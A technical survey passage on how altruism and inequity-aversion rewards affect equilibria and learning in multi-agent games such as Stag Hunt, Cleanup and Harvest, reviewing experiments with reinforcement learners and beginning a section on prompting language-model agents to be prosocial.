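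The formula for p* also shows when altruism has the opposite effect. If both agents have the same weight, p* falls as α rises only if T is greater than S, meaning that when the agents fail to match, the one that tried for the better outcome does worse than the other. Peysakhovich and Lerer's definition of a Stag Hunt guarantees this, since a lone hunter always earns less than a forager. The reverse is true of the two purchasing agents. If they choose different clusters, the one on the better cluster pays $10 and the one on the other cluster pays $18.

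| Belief needed to choose the better option | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt: partner hunts | 75% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Clusters: other agent rents A | 7% | 26% | 36% |

Altruism makes agents more willing to hunt, because they count their partner's benefit from having company, but less willing to leave the expensive cluster, because they count the cost they would leave to their partner. Both are coordination games with a good and a bad equilibrium, and the same reward term enlarges the good equilibrium's basin of attraction in the first game and shrinks it in the second. This explains much of the apparent conflict between the two literatures, although the formula covers only symmetric games with two agents and two actions.

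### Experiments with learning agents

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the theorem on agents trained by policy gradient, which adjusts action probabilities to raise average reward. They first used the Stag Hunt above and varied the payoff for hunting alone. Selfish pairs did poorly. Prosocial pairs hunted together more often, though not always, and pairs with one prosocial agent did almost as well as pairs with two. A developer that controls only one agent can therefore raise that agent's material payoff by also rewarding it for its partner's payoff.

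With five agents, the effect of making one agent prosocial depended on who interacted with whom. Each agent chose one action and played it against all its neighbors. In a star network, where four outer agents are connected only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. In a complete network, where everyone plays everyone, a single prosocial agent had little effect.

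The belief thresholds may explain this. If hunting alone gives a reward of −2, a selfish agent does better by hunting only if it expects more than three-quarters of its neighbors to hunt. An outer agent in the star has only one neighbor, so a central agent that hunts reliably is enough to meet this threshold. In the complete network, one reliable hunter makes up only a quarter of any other agent's neighbors.

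Prosocial rewards failed most clearly in the five-player weak-link game. Each agent chose an effort level from 0 to 5 and received A times the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. Coordination stayed poor even when A was high. The low effective weight on altruism may be partly responsible, but a higher weight would not have removed the bad equilibria, because when everyone makes the same low effort, an agent that alone raises its effort lowers its own payoff without raising anyone else's.

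Random exploration doesn't help much either. If the agents start by choosing effort at random, an agent that raises its effort from 4 to 5 raises the group's minimum only when all four others have chosen 5, which happens on average once in 1,296 rounds. An impartial agent counts the gain to all five agents, but A would still have to be above 259 for the extra effort to raise its average reward. Early training therefore pushes effort down for selfish and impartial agents alike.

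Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained neural networks in four more complex two-player games.

| Game | Safe behavior | Better but riskier behavior | Effect of prosocial rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov Stag Hunt | Pick plants for 1 point each | Step on the stag together for 5 points each; stepping on it alone costs points | Helped somewhat if both agents were prosocial, little if only one was |
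| Harvest | Pick young plants for 1 point | Wait until plants mature and give both agents 2 points | Helped even with one prosocial agent, but less when waiting was very risky |
| Escalation | Stop early | Keep stepping onto the marked square together | Helped, with payoffs changing smoothly as risk and prosociality varied |
| Escalation Pong | End the rally early | Keep the rally going; a miss costs the other agent more the longer the rally | Helped, with agents learning from raw screen images |

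(This Harvest game is not the apple commons that Hughes and colleagues used.)

The first two games differed because of what agents discovered by chance. In Harvest, an agent that wandered at random often picked a mature plant, so agents easily learned that waiting brought more reward. In the Markov Stag Hunt, the stag chased the nearest agent, and that agent usually met it alone. Even a prosocial agent therefore learned to keep away, since its partner was rarely there to benefit. When both agents were prosocial, each also had a reason to join the other, to spare it the loss from meeting the stag alone. In a variant where the stag ran away, the agents almost never caught it together by chance and never learned to hunt.

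These games are more realistic than the theorem's two-by-two table, but they all have the structure of a Stag Hunt. They don't show what prosocial learners would do in a game like the cluster case, where the theory predicts the opposite effect. Peysakhovich and Lerer also assume a partner that can learn. If the partner always forages, an agent gets a higher material payoff by foraging too.

### Does more altruism lower welfare at a stable equilibrium?

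The Stag Hunt with payoffs 2, 1, 1 and −2 has a mixed equilibrium as well as two pure ones. As α rises from 0 to 1, the probability that each agent hunts in the mixed equilibrium falls from 3/4 to 3/8, and each agent's average material payoff falls from 1 to about 0.44. If we count mixed equilibria, the price of anarchy therefore rises from 2 to about 4.6. Over the same range of α, however, learners become more likely to reach the best outcome.

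Lowering p* causes both changes. The mixed equilibrium lies on the border between the two basins, and learners move away from it in one direction or the other. A lower p* makes this equilibrium worse, because more hunters go out alone, but it also moves the border so that more starting points lead to mutual hunting.

Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, proved a general result of this kind for symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs. Let g(x, y) be the material payoff from using strategy x against an opponent who uses y. In a two-player game, strategy y is statically stable if, for every other strategy x close to it,

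g(y, x) + g(y, y) > g(x, x) + g(x, y).

This means that y earns more than x against an opponent who is equally likely to use either. With more players, we imagine them switching from y to x one by one, and y is stable if switching lowers the switcher's payoff on average. If the inequality is reversed for every nearby x, y is "definitely unstable". For altruistic players, the test uses perceived payoffs.

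Suppose all players share the weight α and their equilibrium strategy shifts gradually as α rises. By Milchtaich's theorem, total material welfare then rises if the strategy is stable at every step and falls if it is definitely unstable at every step. In the stable case, let y be the strategy at one weight and x the strategy at a slightly higher weight. Players with the lower weight would lose perceived payoff on average by moving from y to x, and players with the higher weight would lose by moving back. The two groups differ only in how much they care about total welfare, so total welfare must be higher under x.

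His main example is a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. The table shows the payoffs of the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| **Paper** | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 3 | 0 |

The only equilibrium mixes all three actions, and it is stable. As α rises from 0 to 0.4, each player's material payoff at this equilibrium rises from 0.411 to 0.437. Reversing the sign of every payoff leaves the equilibrium strategies unchanged but makes the equilibrium definitely unstable. The same increase in altruism then lowers each player's payoff from −0.411 to −0.437.

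The theorem follows one equilibrium as it shifts, so it can't compare separate equilibria. For example, the equilibrium with the ten agents on the expensive facility costs 19 times the optimum, yet it is stable at α = 0.5 because each agent does worse by leaving alone. It appears as a second equilibrium when α reaches about 0.47, rather than developing gradually out of the good one, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

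Milchtaich also has a version for large changes in α in two-player games, but it requires strategies that are stable against all alternatives, not just nearby ones. A game can have at most one such strategy, so in a Stag Hunt this version covers only one of the two pure equilibria. With payoffs 2, 1, 1 and −2, it covers mutual foraging if α is below 0.5 and mutual hunting if α is above 0.5, but learners may still reach the other equilibrium. This problem doesn't arise in Chicken as long as both players use the same strategy, because cooperation is a strategic substitute in that game.

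That last condition matters for AI agents because two copies of one policy always use the same strategy, while two separately trained networks can come to use different ones. In Chicken, separate learners tend to leave the mixed equilibrium, and one ends up defecting and the other cooperating. Milchtaich notes that when players in a two-player matrix game can change their strategies independently, only strict pure equilibria pass the stability test. These equilibria don't change when α changes slightly, so the theorem no longer applies.

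Whether learners avoid statically unstable equilibria also depends on how they learn. Under replicator dynamics, a standard model of learning and evolution, each action's share grows in proportion to how much its payoff exceeds the average. Milchtaich gives another rock-paper-scissors game in which this process leads to the mixed equilibrium from every starting point that includes all three actions, even though that equilibrium is not statically stable. Altruism can therefore worsen an equilibrium that learners reliably reach. In this game, raising α from 0 to 0.4 lowers each player's material payoff at the equilibrium from 0.069 to 0.038.

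The result is most reassuring for a developer who has many copies of one policy at a stable equilibrium and raises their altruism weight in small steps. It is less reassuring for a developer who trains deep networks from scratch, since each training run may reach a different equilibrium.

### Averages over starting points

If the size of an equilibrium's basin of attraction measures how likely learners are to reach it, we can average over equilibria, weighted by basin size, instead of looking only at the worst. Panageas and Piliouras (2014) define the average price of anarchy this way in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*. They start the agents from uniformly random mixed strategies, run replicator dynamics, and divide the average cost of the outcomes by the optimal cost.

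Many inefficient equilibria have no effect on this average. Panageas and Piliouras prove that in linear congestion games, replicator dynamics almost never lead to an unstable equilibrium. With n agents and n identical machines, for example, the agents end up on separate machines from almost every starting point, so the average price of anarchy is 1. No altruism weight can improve the equilibrium in which every agent picks a machine at random, but that equilibrium does not affect the average.

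They also study games in which two agents each earn 1 if they agree on one option, w if they agree on the other, and nothing if they disagree. The price of anarchy grows without limit as w increases, but the average price of anarchy for the whole class is between 1.15 and 1.21. Altruism makes no difference here, because the agents always earn the same amount.

Learners tend to do well in these games because the better equilibrium also has the larger basin of attraction. In a Stag Hunt, the worse equilibrium often has the larger basin. Panageas and Piliouras use the payoffs T, R, P, S = 4, 5, 2, 0 and find that selfish agents reach mutual hunting from only 26% of starting points. With these payoffs, a selfish agent prefers to hunt only if it believes its partner will hunt with probability above 2/3. An altruism weight of 1/3 lowers this threshold to 1/3, which exactly swaps the sizes of the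 two basins.

| Stag Hunt with payoffs 4, 5, 2, 0 | α = 0 | α = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points that lead to mutual hunting | 26% | 74% |
| Average total payoff, out of 10 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| Average price of anarchy | 1.79 | 1.19 |
| Price of anarchy | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Such calculations are easy with two actions but quickly become difficult with more. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) gives a test for convergence that uses only the payoffs and the starting point. In coordination games with two players and two actions, the test identifies an equilibrium's whole basin, but in larger games it may identify only part. In *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games*, Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues (2024) instead derive the average size of each equilibrium's basin across random games with very many actions.

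For more than two agents, simulation is often the practical choice. Wesley and Brown (2026), in *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy*, generated 18,000 random problems in which two to six agents each choose one of several resources. Welfare is the total value of the resources that at least one agent has chosen. Each agent maximises its marginal contribution to welfare, so it makes the same choices as an impartial agent. The agents took turns switching to their best option until none could do better by switching.

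In valid utility games like these, the worst equilibrium always achieves at least half the optimal welfare. The simulated agents always did better than that, averaging 98.5% of the optimum. For the worst order of moves in each problem, the average was 96.1%.

Learning accounts for only a little of this result. Choosing at random among each problem's equilibria would have achieved 98.1%, so most of these problems had no very bad equilibrium. In the 9,647 problems whose equilibria differed in welfare, the agents averaged 97.2%, compared with 96.5% for a random choice.

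Results were less reliable when agents could not see what all the others were doing and assumed the unseen ones did nothing. Wesley and Brown tested about 270,000 versions of the problems, most with some of this information missing. In about 4% of them, welfare could end up at or below half the optimum, and some groups switched back and forth forever. The problems were random and involved few agents, so these figures may not apply to a particular system. Wesley and Brown also did not compare the results with those of selfish agents.

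Average and worst-case ratios can both change even when learners' behaviour does not, which is another weakness that Piliouras and colleagues emphasise. Adding 10 to every payoff in the Stag Hunt above, for example, doesn't affect how learners behave, but it lowers the price of anarchy from 2.5 to 1.25. A designer should therefore also look at the absolute loss, which is 6 in both cases.

### When the worst case still matters

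Averages are a good guide under three assumptions, each of which can fail: the starting points are realistic, gains in one group can make up for losses in another, and nobody is trying to bring about the bad outcome.

Independent coin tosses are a poor model of agents that share a developer. If each of the ten agents starts on the expensive facility with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that they get stuck is q⁹. This is 0.2% for a fair coin but 39% if q is 0.9, which might happen if their training data made the expensive facility look like the usual choice. If all ten are copies that make the same first choice, they get stuck whenever they choose the expensive facility.

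Agents may also inherit a convention. Suppose the expensive facility was the only one when the agents began, and the cheap one opened later. Selfish agents would move at once, while agents with α = 0.5 would stay. The size of the basin doesn't matter here because the group is already in the bad equilibrium. Exploration could still move the agents out of it, but developers often turn exploration off before deployment.

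An adversary can create such a starting point. The owner of the expensive facility could attract all ten agents with a temporary discount and then raise the price. Selfish agents would leave once the price rose above 10, but agents with α = 0.9 would stay at prices up to 100. If one agent switched to the cheap facility, the owner could offer it a small rebate to return before others followed.

Finally, a small probability matters if the harm is severe or the developer runs many groups. Across 10,000 groups of ten, a 0.2% chance of getting stuck means that about 20 do. The average cost is close to the optimum, but each of those 20 groups incurs 19 times the optimal cost. Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem. A developer that trains 100 groups from random starts has an 82% chance of never seeing one get stuck. A single calculation, however, can check whether any agent would leave the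 expensive facility while the others stay.

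## Experiments with prosocial learners in social dilemmas

In a Stag Hunt, a prosocial reward only has to steer learners to a good equilibrium that already exists. Most other experiments with prosocial learners use games in which agents also seem to gain by exploiting cooperative partners. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues gave reinforcement learners a reward that penalises unequal earnings, and later research followed their approach.

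### A penalty for unequal earnings

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the formula in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games about bargaining, trust and public goods. If agent i has a material payoff of rᵢ and there are N agents, its perceived payoff is

rᵢ − e/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − g/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other agents j. The first penalty, with weight e, grows as others get ahead of the agent (disadvantageous inequity). The second, with weight g, grows as the agent gets ahead of others (advantageous inequity). Hughes and colleagues nickname the penalties "envy" and "guilt", which is convenient, though each is only a number subtracted from a reward. The literature usually writes the weights as α and β.

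Suppose one of five agents earns 10 and the others earn 6 each, and both weights are 0.5. The leader is 4 ahead of everyone, so it perceives 10 − 2 = 8. Each of the others is 4 behind one agent out of four, so it perceives 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. A trailing agent could raise its perceived payoff by lowering the leader's, whereas an altruism weight never rewards harm in this way.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, altruism can remove the equilibrium of mutual defection, whereas inequity aversion can only add mutual cooperation as a second, better equilibrium. Two agents that both cooperate earn the same and incur no penalty. An agent that defects on a cooperator earns T but incurs a penalty of g(T − S) for being ahead. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if g is at least (T − R)/(T − S), a threshold that Hashidate derives. It is 0.4 in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Mutual defection remains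 an equilibrium at any weights, because an agent that switches to cooperating alone earns less and also falls behind the other.

Envy makes the better equilibrium, mutual cooperation, harder to reach. With g = 0.6 and no envy, an agent in this game cooperates if it thinks its partner will cooperate with probability above 1/2. Setting e to 1 raises this threshold to 6/7. Envy is therefore useful only if the agents can punish defectors.

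In games that unfold over time, agents earn rewards at different moments, and a comparison at a single step would show inequality whenever anyone ate an apple. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards. Agent i's smoothed reward at step t is

zᵢ(t) = γλ · zᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t),

where γ is the usual discount on future rewards and λ sets how fast old rewards fade. Every agent can see everyone's smoothed reward.

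The penalty applies at every step while a gap lasts, so small weights can have large effects. If γλ is 0.95 and g is 0.05, an apple that puts an agent ahead of everyone else brings a penalty of only 0.05 at first. If nobody earns anything more, the penalties add up to 1 as the lead fades, the apple's full value. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a guilt weight of 0.05 and an envy weight of 5.

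### Cleanup and Harvest

They tested these rewards in two grid-world games that later researchers have used repeatedly. In both games, five agents each get a reward of 1 for every apple they eat. An episode of Harvest, one of the two games, lasts 1,000 steps.

Cleanup is a public-goods game, in which someone has to give something up to provide what everyone shares. Apples grow in a field only if a separate body of water is clean enough, and waste keeps building up in the water. The game starts with too much waste for any apples to grow. Cleaning earns no reward and takes an agent away from the apples, so each agent does best if others clean.

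Harvest is the apple commons mentioned earlier, in which agents ruin the orchard if they pick too fast. In each step, an apple regrows in an empty spot with 5% probability if at least three apples remain nearby, 2% if two remain and 0.5% if one remains. If none remain, the spot stays empty until the episode ends.

Agents in both games can also fire a beam that subtracts 1 from the reward of the agent that fires it and 50 from the reward of the agent it hits. A single hit therefore lowers the group's total reward by as much as 51 apples would add.

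The agents learned by A3C, a policy-gradient method that gathers experience from many copies of the game at once. Selfish agents did badly in both games. The effect of inequity aversion depended on the game.

| | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cleanup** | Large improvement, but only if most of the group had the penalty | No improvement |
| **Harvest** | Small improvement | Large improvement, even with one such agent in five, at a high cost in fines |

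In Cleanup, when all five agents had the guilt penalty, two of them regularly cleaned and the group collected many apples. Cleaning directly reduces guilt because it produces apples for the agents that are behind. In Harvest, how far ahead an agent is depends on where the apples happen to be, so guilt gives only a noisy signal that it should hold back. Envy worked there because agents that held back fell behind those that overharvested and used the beam to fine them, which taught the overharvesters to stop. But the fines used up much of what the group gained in apples.

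A simple model by Hughes and colleagues helps to explain why guilt works only when enough other agents cooperate. Suppose that a share x of a large group cooperates, and that in the short term defectors earn d and cooperators earn a smaller amount c. A defector is d − c ahead of each cooperator, so its guilt penalty is g · (d − c) · x. (Here g includes the guilt that accumulates while a lead lasts, so it isn't comparable with 0.05.) Cooperating is better only if g · x is above 1. With g = 2, for example, more than half the group must already be cooperating. Guilt can therefore sustain cooperation more easily than it can start it. According to Hughes and colleagues, early learning in Cleanup produces several cooperators, while in Harvest agents first learn to defect.

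In another test, delaying the penalties eliminated the benefit. Overharvesting brings apples now and scarcity much later, and learners are poor at connecting an action with a distant result. A prompt penalty reaches them while they are still overharvesting. Part of the success therefore came from the timing of the penalties, and a well-timed signal unrelated to equality might have produced some of the same benefit.

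Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", since cooperation in Cleanup depended on nearly everyone having the penalty.

### When every agent gets the group total

A simpler idea is to reward every agent with the group's total, which corresponds to an altruism weight of α = 1. No agent then has an incentive to leave the group's best outcome, but agents have a harder time learning which of their own actions help, a problem called credit assignment.

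Researchers describe two difficulties in learning from a group's total reward. The spurious-reward problem is that an agent receives credit for what others did, as happened to the agent that learned to walk away from resources. This problem grows with the number of agents, N. If their rewards vary independently and by similar amounts, the variance of the total is N times that of one agent's reward, so an agent needs roughly N times as many episodes to detect the same effect of its own action. The lazy-agent problem is that an agent can receive a good reward while contributing nothing. Such an agent has failed to learn rather than become selfish, since its perceived payoff would rise if it found something useful to do.

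*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi et al., 2025) provides the clearest evidence that incentives and credit assignment both matter. SocialJax is a suite of nine social dilemmas that runs on graphics processors, which makes training at least 50 times faster than in the older Melting Pot suite. The agents learn by PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change a policy. They exchange fixed shares of their rewards, and the paper's "reward ratio" equals the altruism weight α. The table gives average returns for six of the games.

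| Game | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Coins (taking the other agent's coins harms it) | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Coop Mining (iron alone, or gold together) | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement (tokens gain value when given away) | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
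| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

In Clean Up, the return rises from 0 to 1,780 as α rises to 0.5, then falls by almost half. Incentives can't explain the fall, because a higher α only reduces the incentive to leave the best outcome. Guo and colleagues suggest that the cause is credit assignment. A high α may instead stabilise a poor division of labour, much as it kept ten agents on an expensive facility. These figures are consistent with both explanations. The returns at α = 0.5 and 0.75 also vary widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 340 and 410.

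In Harvest: Open and Gift Refinement, by contrast, the common reward works best, so the better incentives outweigh any loss in learning. Harvest: Open also shows something like a threshold. A weight of 0.25 barely changes the return, while 0.5 quadruples it, so a designer who tried only a small weight would conclude that altruism has no effect.

### Social value orientation and mixed groups

All five agents usually had the same reward in the early experiments. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether groups do better if their members differ. They borrowed a measure from social psychology called social value orientation, which describes how someone prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. An agent's reward angle is

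θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

The angle is 0° if the agent gets all the reward, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if the others get all the reward. Each agent has a target angle, and its perceived payoff is its own reward minus w times the distance between the actual angle and the target.

Unlike an altruism weight, this penalty depends only on the ratio of rewards, so it stays the same if everyone's rewards double. An agent with a target of 45° incurs a penalty for getting less than the others as well as for getting more, and one with a target of 90° incurs a penalty for taking any share at all.

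McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. An equality score of 1 means all agents earned the same.

| Population | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality |
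|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 45° | 1 | 0.54 | 666 | 0.97 |
| All 90° | 564 | 0.41 | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 6 | 0.38 | 764 | 0.95 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,939 | 0.87 | 1,168 | 0.76 |

When all the agents had a target of 90°, most did the prosocial work and a few ate the apples. McKee and colleagues regard this as a variant of the lazy-agent problem in which most agents neglect to earn anything themselves. They also compared the median agent's return, because total returns don't show this inequality. In HarvestPatch, the median was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones; in Cleanup, it was 14.4 and 4.2.

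They credit diversity with the improvement, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The mixed populations had average targets from 15° to 75°, while the uniform ones had targets of 0°, 45° or 90°. No uniform population had a target of 75°, so the good results of the mixed populations with that average may come from the angle rather than the mixture. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, mixing made little difference to total returns. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets had no significant effect on the median return in Cleanup, but it helped slightly in HarvestPatch when the average target was high.

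Later results from SocialJax add to the doubt. Groups whose agents all had the same target earned 51 in Clean Up at 45°, but 1,060 at 67.5° and 1,411 at 90°, so a high return at 75° doesn't seem to require a mixture of targets. McKee and colleagues do show that the targets affected behaviour as one would hope. In one mixed Cleanup population, agents with higher targets cleaned more and left for the river while there were still apples to eat.

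### Later tests of inequity aversion

The 2018 and 2020 results used older learning algorithms and weights chosen by searching for whatever worked best. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, retested the inequity-averse agent with PPO. They chose the weights using three training runs, froze them, then trained the agents from scratch eight more times. The table shows average returns from these new runs for the settings with the highest collective return in tuning.

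| Reward | Cleanup, five agents: total | Poorest agent | Harvest, seven agents: total | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Inequity-averse, as in 2018 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Own reward plus a share of others' average | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Inequity-averse with a forecast | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

The Cleanup result was confirmed, with inequity-averse agents earning almost four times as much as selfish ones. The benefit depended on group size, however. Inequity-averse agents earned 820 in groups of three, 964 in groups of five and 345 in groups of seven.

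The 2018 Harvest result did not replicate. The agents either almost stopped harvesting or fined one another. Their average of −1,935 has a 95% interval of ±4,576, almost exactly what one run near −15,500 and seven near zero would produce. So even without a very bad run, the agents seem to have done worse than selfish ones. The experiment differed from the 2018 one in that it had seven agents instead of five, let them see the whole map, and used a different learning algorithm. But the reward relies on fines of 50 to protect apples worth 1, which leaves little room for error.

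The third reward in the table is close to plain altruism. It produced the highest totals of the four in both games, but left the poorest agent with nothing or almost nothing. In Cleanup, the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. In Harvest, one agent took about 560 of the 657 points, and the poorest earned less than it would have among selfish agents. This inequality may not matter to a developer whose agents all work for one owner. If each agent works for a different customer, some customers would be better off with a group of selfish agents.

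Some of the improvement in Harvest may not come from concern for others. As a control, Mohamed and colleagues trained agents whose extra reward only rescaled their own earnings. These agents earned 302 in total, 43% more than ordinary selfish agents, and the poorest of them earned 31. Few experiments on prosocial rewards include such a control, which makes it hard to tell how much of a gain comes from the social term.

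### Fairer ways to share the work

Smoothed rewards reflect only past rewards, which creates a problem in Cleanup. An agent that has been cleaning appears far behind in reward, even though apples are about to grow for it, and one that has just eaten appears far ahead. A strong guilt penalty led agents not to eat at all, so Mohamed and colleagues had to use a weak one.

They solved this by crediting each agent with what it could expect to earn next. Their agents also did not need access to others' rewards, which rival developers would have no reason to share. Instead, each agent estimated those rewards by learning a model of its own reward and applying it to what it saw others do. With both changes, five agents in Cleanup each took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning, and the poorest earned 252 of the group's total of 1,353. However, when the agents could see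 only a 15-by-15 window of the map, their forecasts of future earnings became misleading and cooperation collapsed.

Wei and colleagues also use expected future rewards, combined with altruism and a preference for equality. They report higher collective rewards and more equality than with inequity-averse agents in Cleanup and Harvest. In their experiments, altruism encouraged agents to contribute to the public good, while the preference for equality encouraged them to share the work.

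Xu and colleagues build fairness into the altruistic term itself. Agent i maximises

log Vᵢ + α · Σ log Vⱼ,

where V is an agent's expected long-run reward and the sum covers the other agents. This is a form of proportional fairness, an idea from telecommunications. Because of the logarithm, one more apple counts five times as much for an agent that expects 2 apples as for one that expects 10. An agent can't make up for starving one partner by feeding another.

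With seven agents in Cleanup and α = 1, this reward led to about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 when agents maximised the plain sum. Under the plain sum, only two agents learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient was near 0.8, where 0 means perfect equality and a value close to 1 means one agent has everything. The fair reward worked best at α = 0.7 and worst at α = 1, as one would expect if a fully shared reward makes credit assignment harder.

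This evidence is promising but limited. Xu and colleagues used one game, with episodes of 100 steps and 300,000 training steps in total. Mohamed and colleagues trained for five million steps in the same game, so agents that maximise the plain sum may just need longer to learn. There is also no proof that the method converges to an equilibrium.

### Agents that are not alike

In all these experiments, the agents have the same abilities and value apples equally, so a gap in earnings usually means that an agent is taking more or working less. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents in a version of Harvest where five earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5, so agents could earn different amounts even if they collected the same number of apples.

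Low earners with the Fehr–Schmidt reward were always behind, whatever they did, and the penalty was so heavy that they stopped moving. The high earners then collected the remaining apples. With social value orientation, the low earners instead fired at the high earners, which narrowed the gap because the beam in this version removes an agent for 25 steps. Neither reward distinguished inequality caused by the agents' circumstances from inequality caused by their conduct.

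Before comparing agents, Demir and colleagues rescale each agent's smoothed reward to its own range so far, with 0 as the lowest value and 1 as the highest. They also let the designer give stronger social terms to agents with more influence. With these changes, the low earners took part again and stopped singling out the high earners. A designer with varied customers would need some correction of this kind, because a purchasing agent for a small firm will always earn less than one for a large firm.

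Another weakness is that designers choose the penalty's weight by trial and error. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) instead estimated it from data on 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a risky lottery, sometimes for a partner as well as themselves. The weight measures how much more a person's happiness fell after a partner's bad result when they had made the choice themselves. Mehta and Shah then trained two agents that took turns making similar choices, penalizing an agent when its risky choice left its partner with less than the lottery's average payoff.

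With the estimated weight of 1.118, the agents chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the human figure of 48.4%. Selfish agents chose it 10.1% of the time, and agents with a weight of 1 chose it 39.8% of the time. The close match with humans could easily be luck, because the estimate has a standard error of 7.39, so the data hardly distinguish 1.118 from 0 or 5, and each of the agents' figures comes from a single training run.

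Even a sound estimate of the guilt weight would serve to imitate human guilt rather than to raise material welfare. The agents' total return fell from 22.7 with no guilt to 18.4 with the estimated weight. The lower figure may already subtract the guilt penalty, but adding it back gives about 21.3, which is still below 22.7. This lottery is also not a social dilemma like Cleanup, where guilt would have to raise material welfare.

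### How the choice of games affects the results

Most of this evidence comes from a handful of small games. Every social dilemma study described here uses Cleanup, Harvest or both, often with different maps, group sizes and rules. When a method succeeds in one game and fails in the other, as inequity aversion did in the 2026 tests, the evidence doesn't show which result is typical.

The researchers also tuned the weights on the same games they used to get their results. McKee and colleagues set w to the value that gave all-altruist populations the highest return, and Guo and colleagues did the same before they varied the angle. This favours high angles in both comparisons. Mohamed and colleagues guarded against lucky runs by testing on new ones, but they still tuned separately for each game and group size, with 108 candidate settings for five agents in Cleanup alone. A developer could tune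 weights this way in a good simulation of its own system, but couldn't expect a weight copied from one of these papers to work.

Agents in these studies also mostly play with partners from their own training group or population. Guo and colleagues took most of their games from Melting Pot, which tests agents with unfamiliar partners, but they report returns for groups that trained together. High returns with training partners don't show that an agent would do well with strangers.

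The most important limitation in comparing these experiments with price-of-anarchy results is that researchers choose games in which selfish learners fail. They check each game by plotting what an agent earns from cooperating and from defecting as the number of other cooperators changes. A game counts as a social dilemma only if defecting is sometimes the better choice. This is reasonable for studying how to improve outcomes among selfish agents, but it excludes games in which selfish agents already do well and altruism could only do harm. For example, the game with ten agents and two facilities fails the test because selfish agents always choose the lower-cost facility, and only altruists can get stuck on the higher-cost one.

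The games that pass the test also suit altruism in another way. The plots show mainly fear, as in a Stag Hunt, in six of the nine SocialJax games, including Coins and all three versions of Harvest. They show mainly greed in Clean Up, Coop Mining and Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena. These results may apply only to the two policies that Guo and colleagues compared in each game.

The SocialJax games are also built around acts in which an agent gives up some reward to help the others, such as cleaning a river, leaving apples to regrow or giving tokens away, so altruism helps in them, as expected. The cluster game, where an agent that moves alone to the better option hurts the other agent, also meets the formal definition of a social dilemma, but none of these studies trained prosocial learners in a game like it.

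## Language-model agents told or trained to be altruistic

The learners in Cleanup and Harvest are altruistic because a researcher wrote other agents' earnings into their reward. A developer who builds the two purchasing agents from a language model can more easily add a line to the prompt telling each agent to consider the other firm's bill too. How much that bill counts then depends on the model.

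A developer can give a language-model agent a prosocial disposition through an instruction, a persona or fine-tuning. An instruction states an aim, such as benefiting the whole group. A persona describes a character or its beliefs, such as a villager who wants to preserve a lake. Fine-tuning trains the model further on rewards or example choices, so that it behaves prosocially even when the prompt doesn't ask it to.

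None of these gives the agent a fixed altruism weight across situations. A prompt contains no such number, and its effect can vary with the model, the game and the rest of the agent's input. Fine-tuning can use an exact α during training, but the deployed model no longer receives that reward and acts on what it learned in the training games. The same is true of the learners in Cleanup, but researchers usually test them in the same game they were trained in.

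Game theory predicts an altruistic language model's failure if an impartial agent that understood the game would have failed in the same way. Otherwise, the model has misread the game or the instruction.

### What models make of the word "altruistic"

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three small models set to low reasoning effort (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for repeated games. Half the prompts asked for a "Collective" strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half asked for a "Selfish" one. Each model described its strategy in words and then turned it into code. The resulting 9,216 strategies played in groups of 4 to 256 for 20 rounds. Each strategy received only the number of other players that had cooperated in the previous round.

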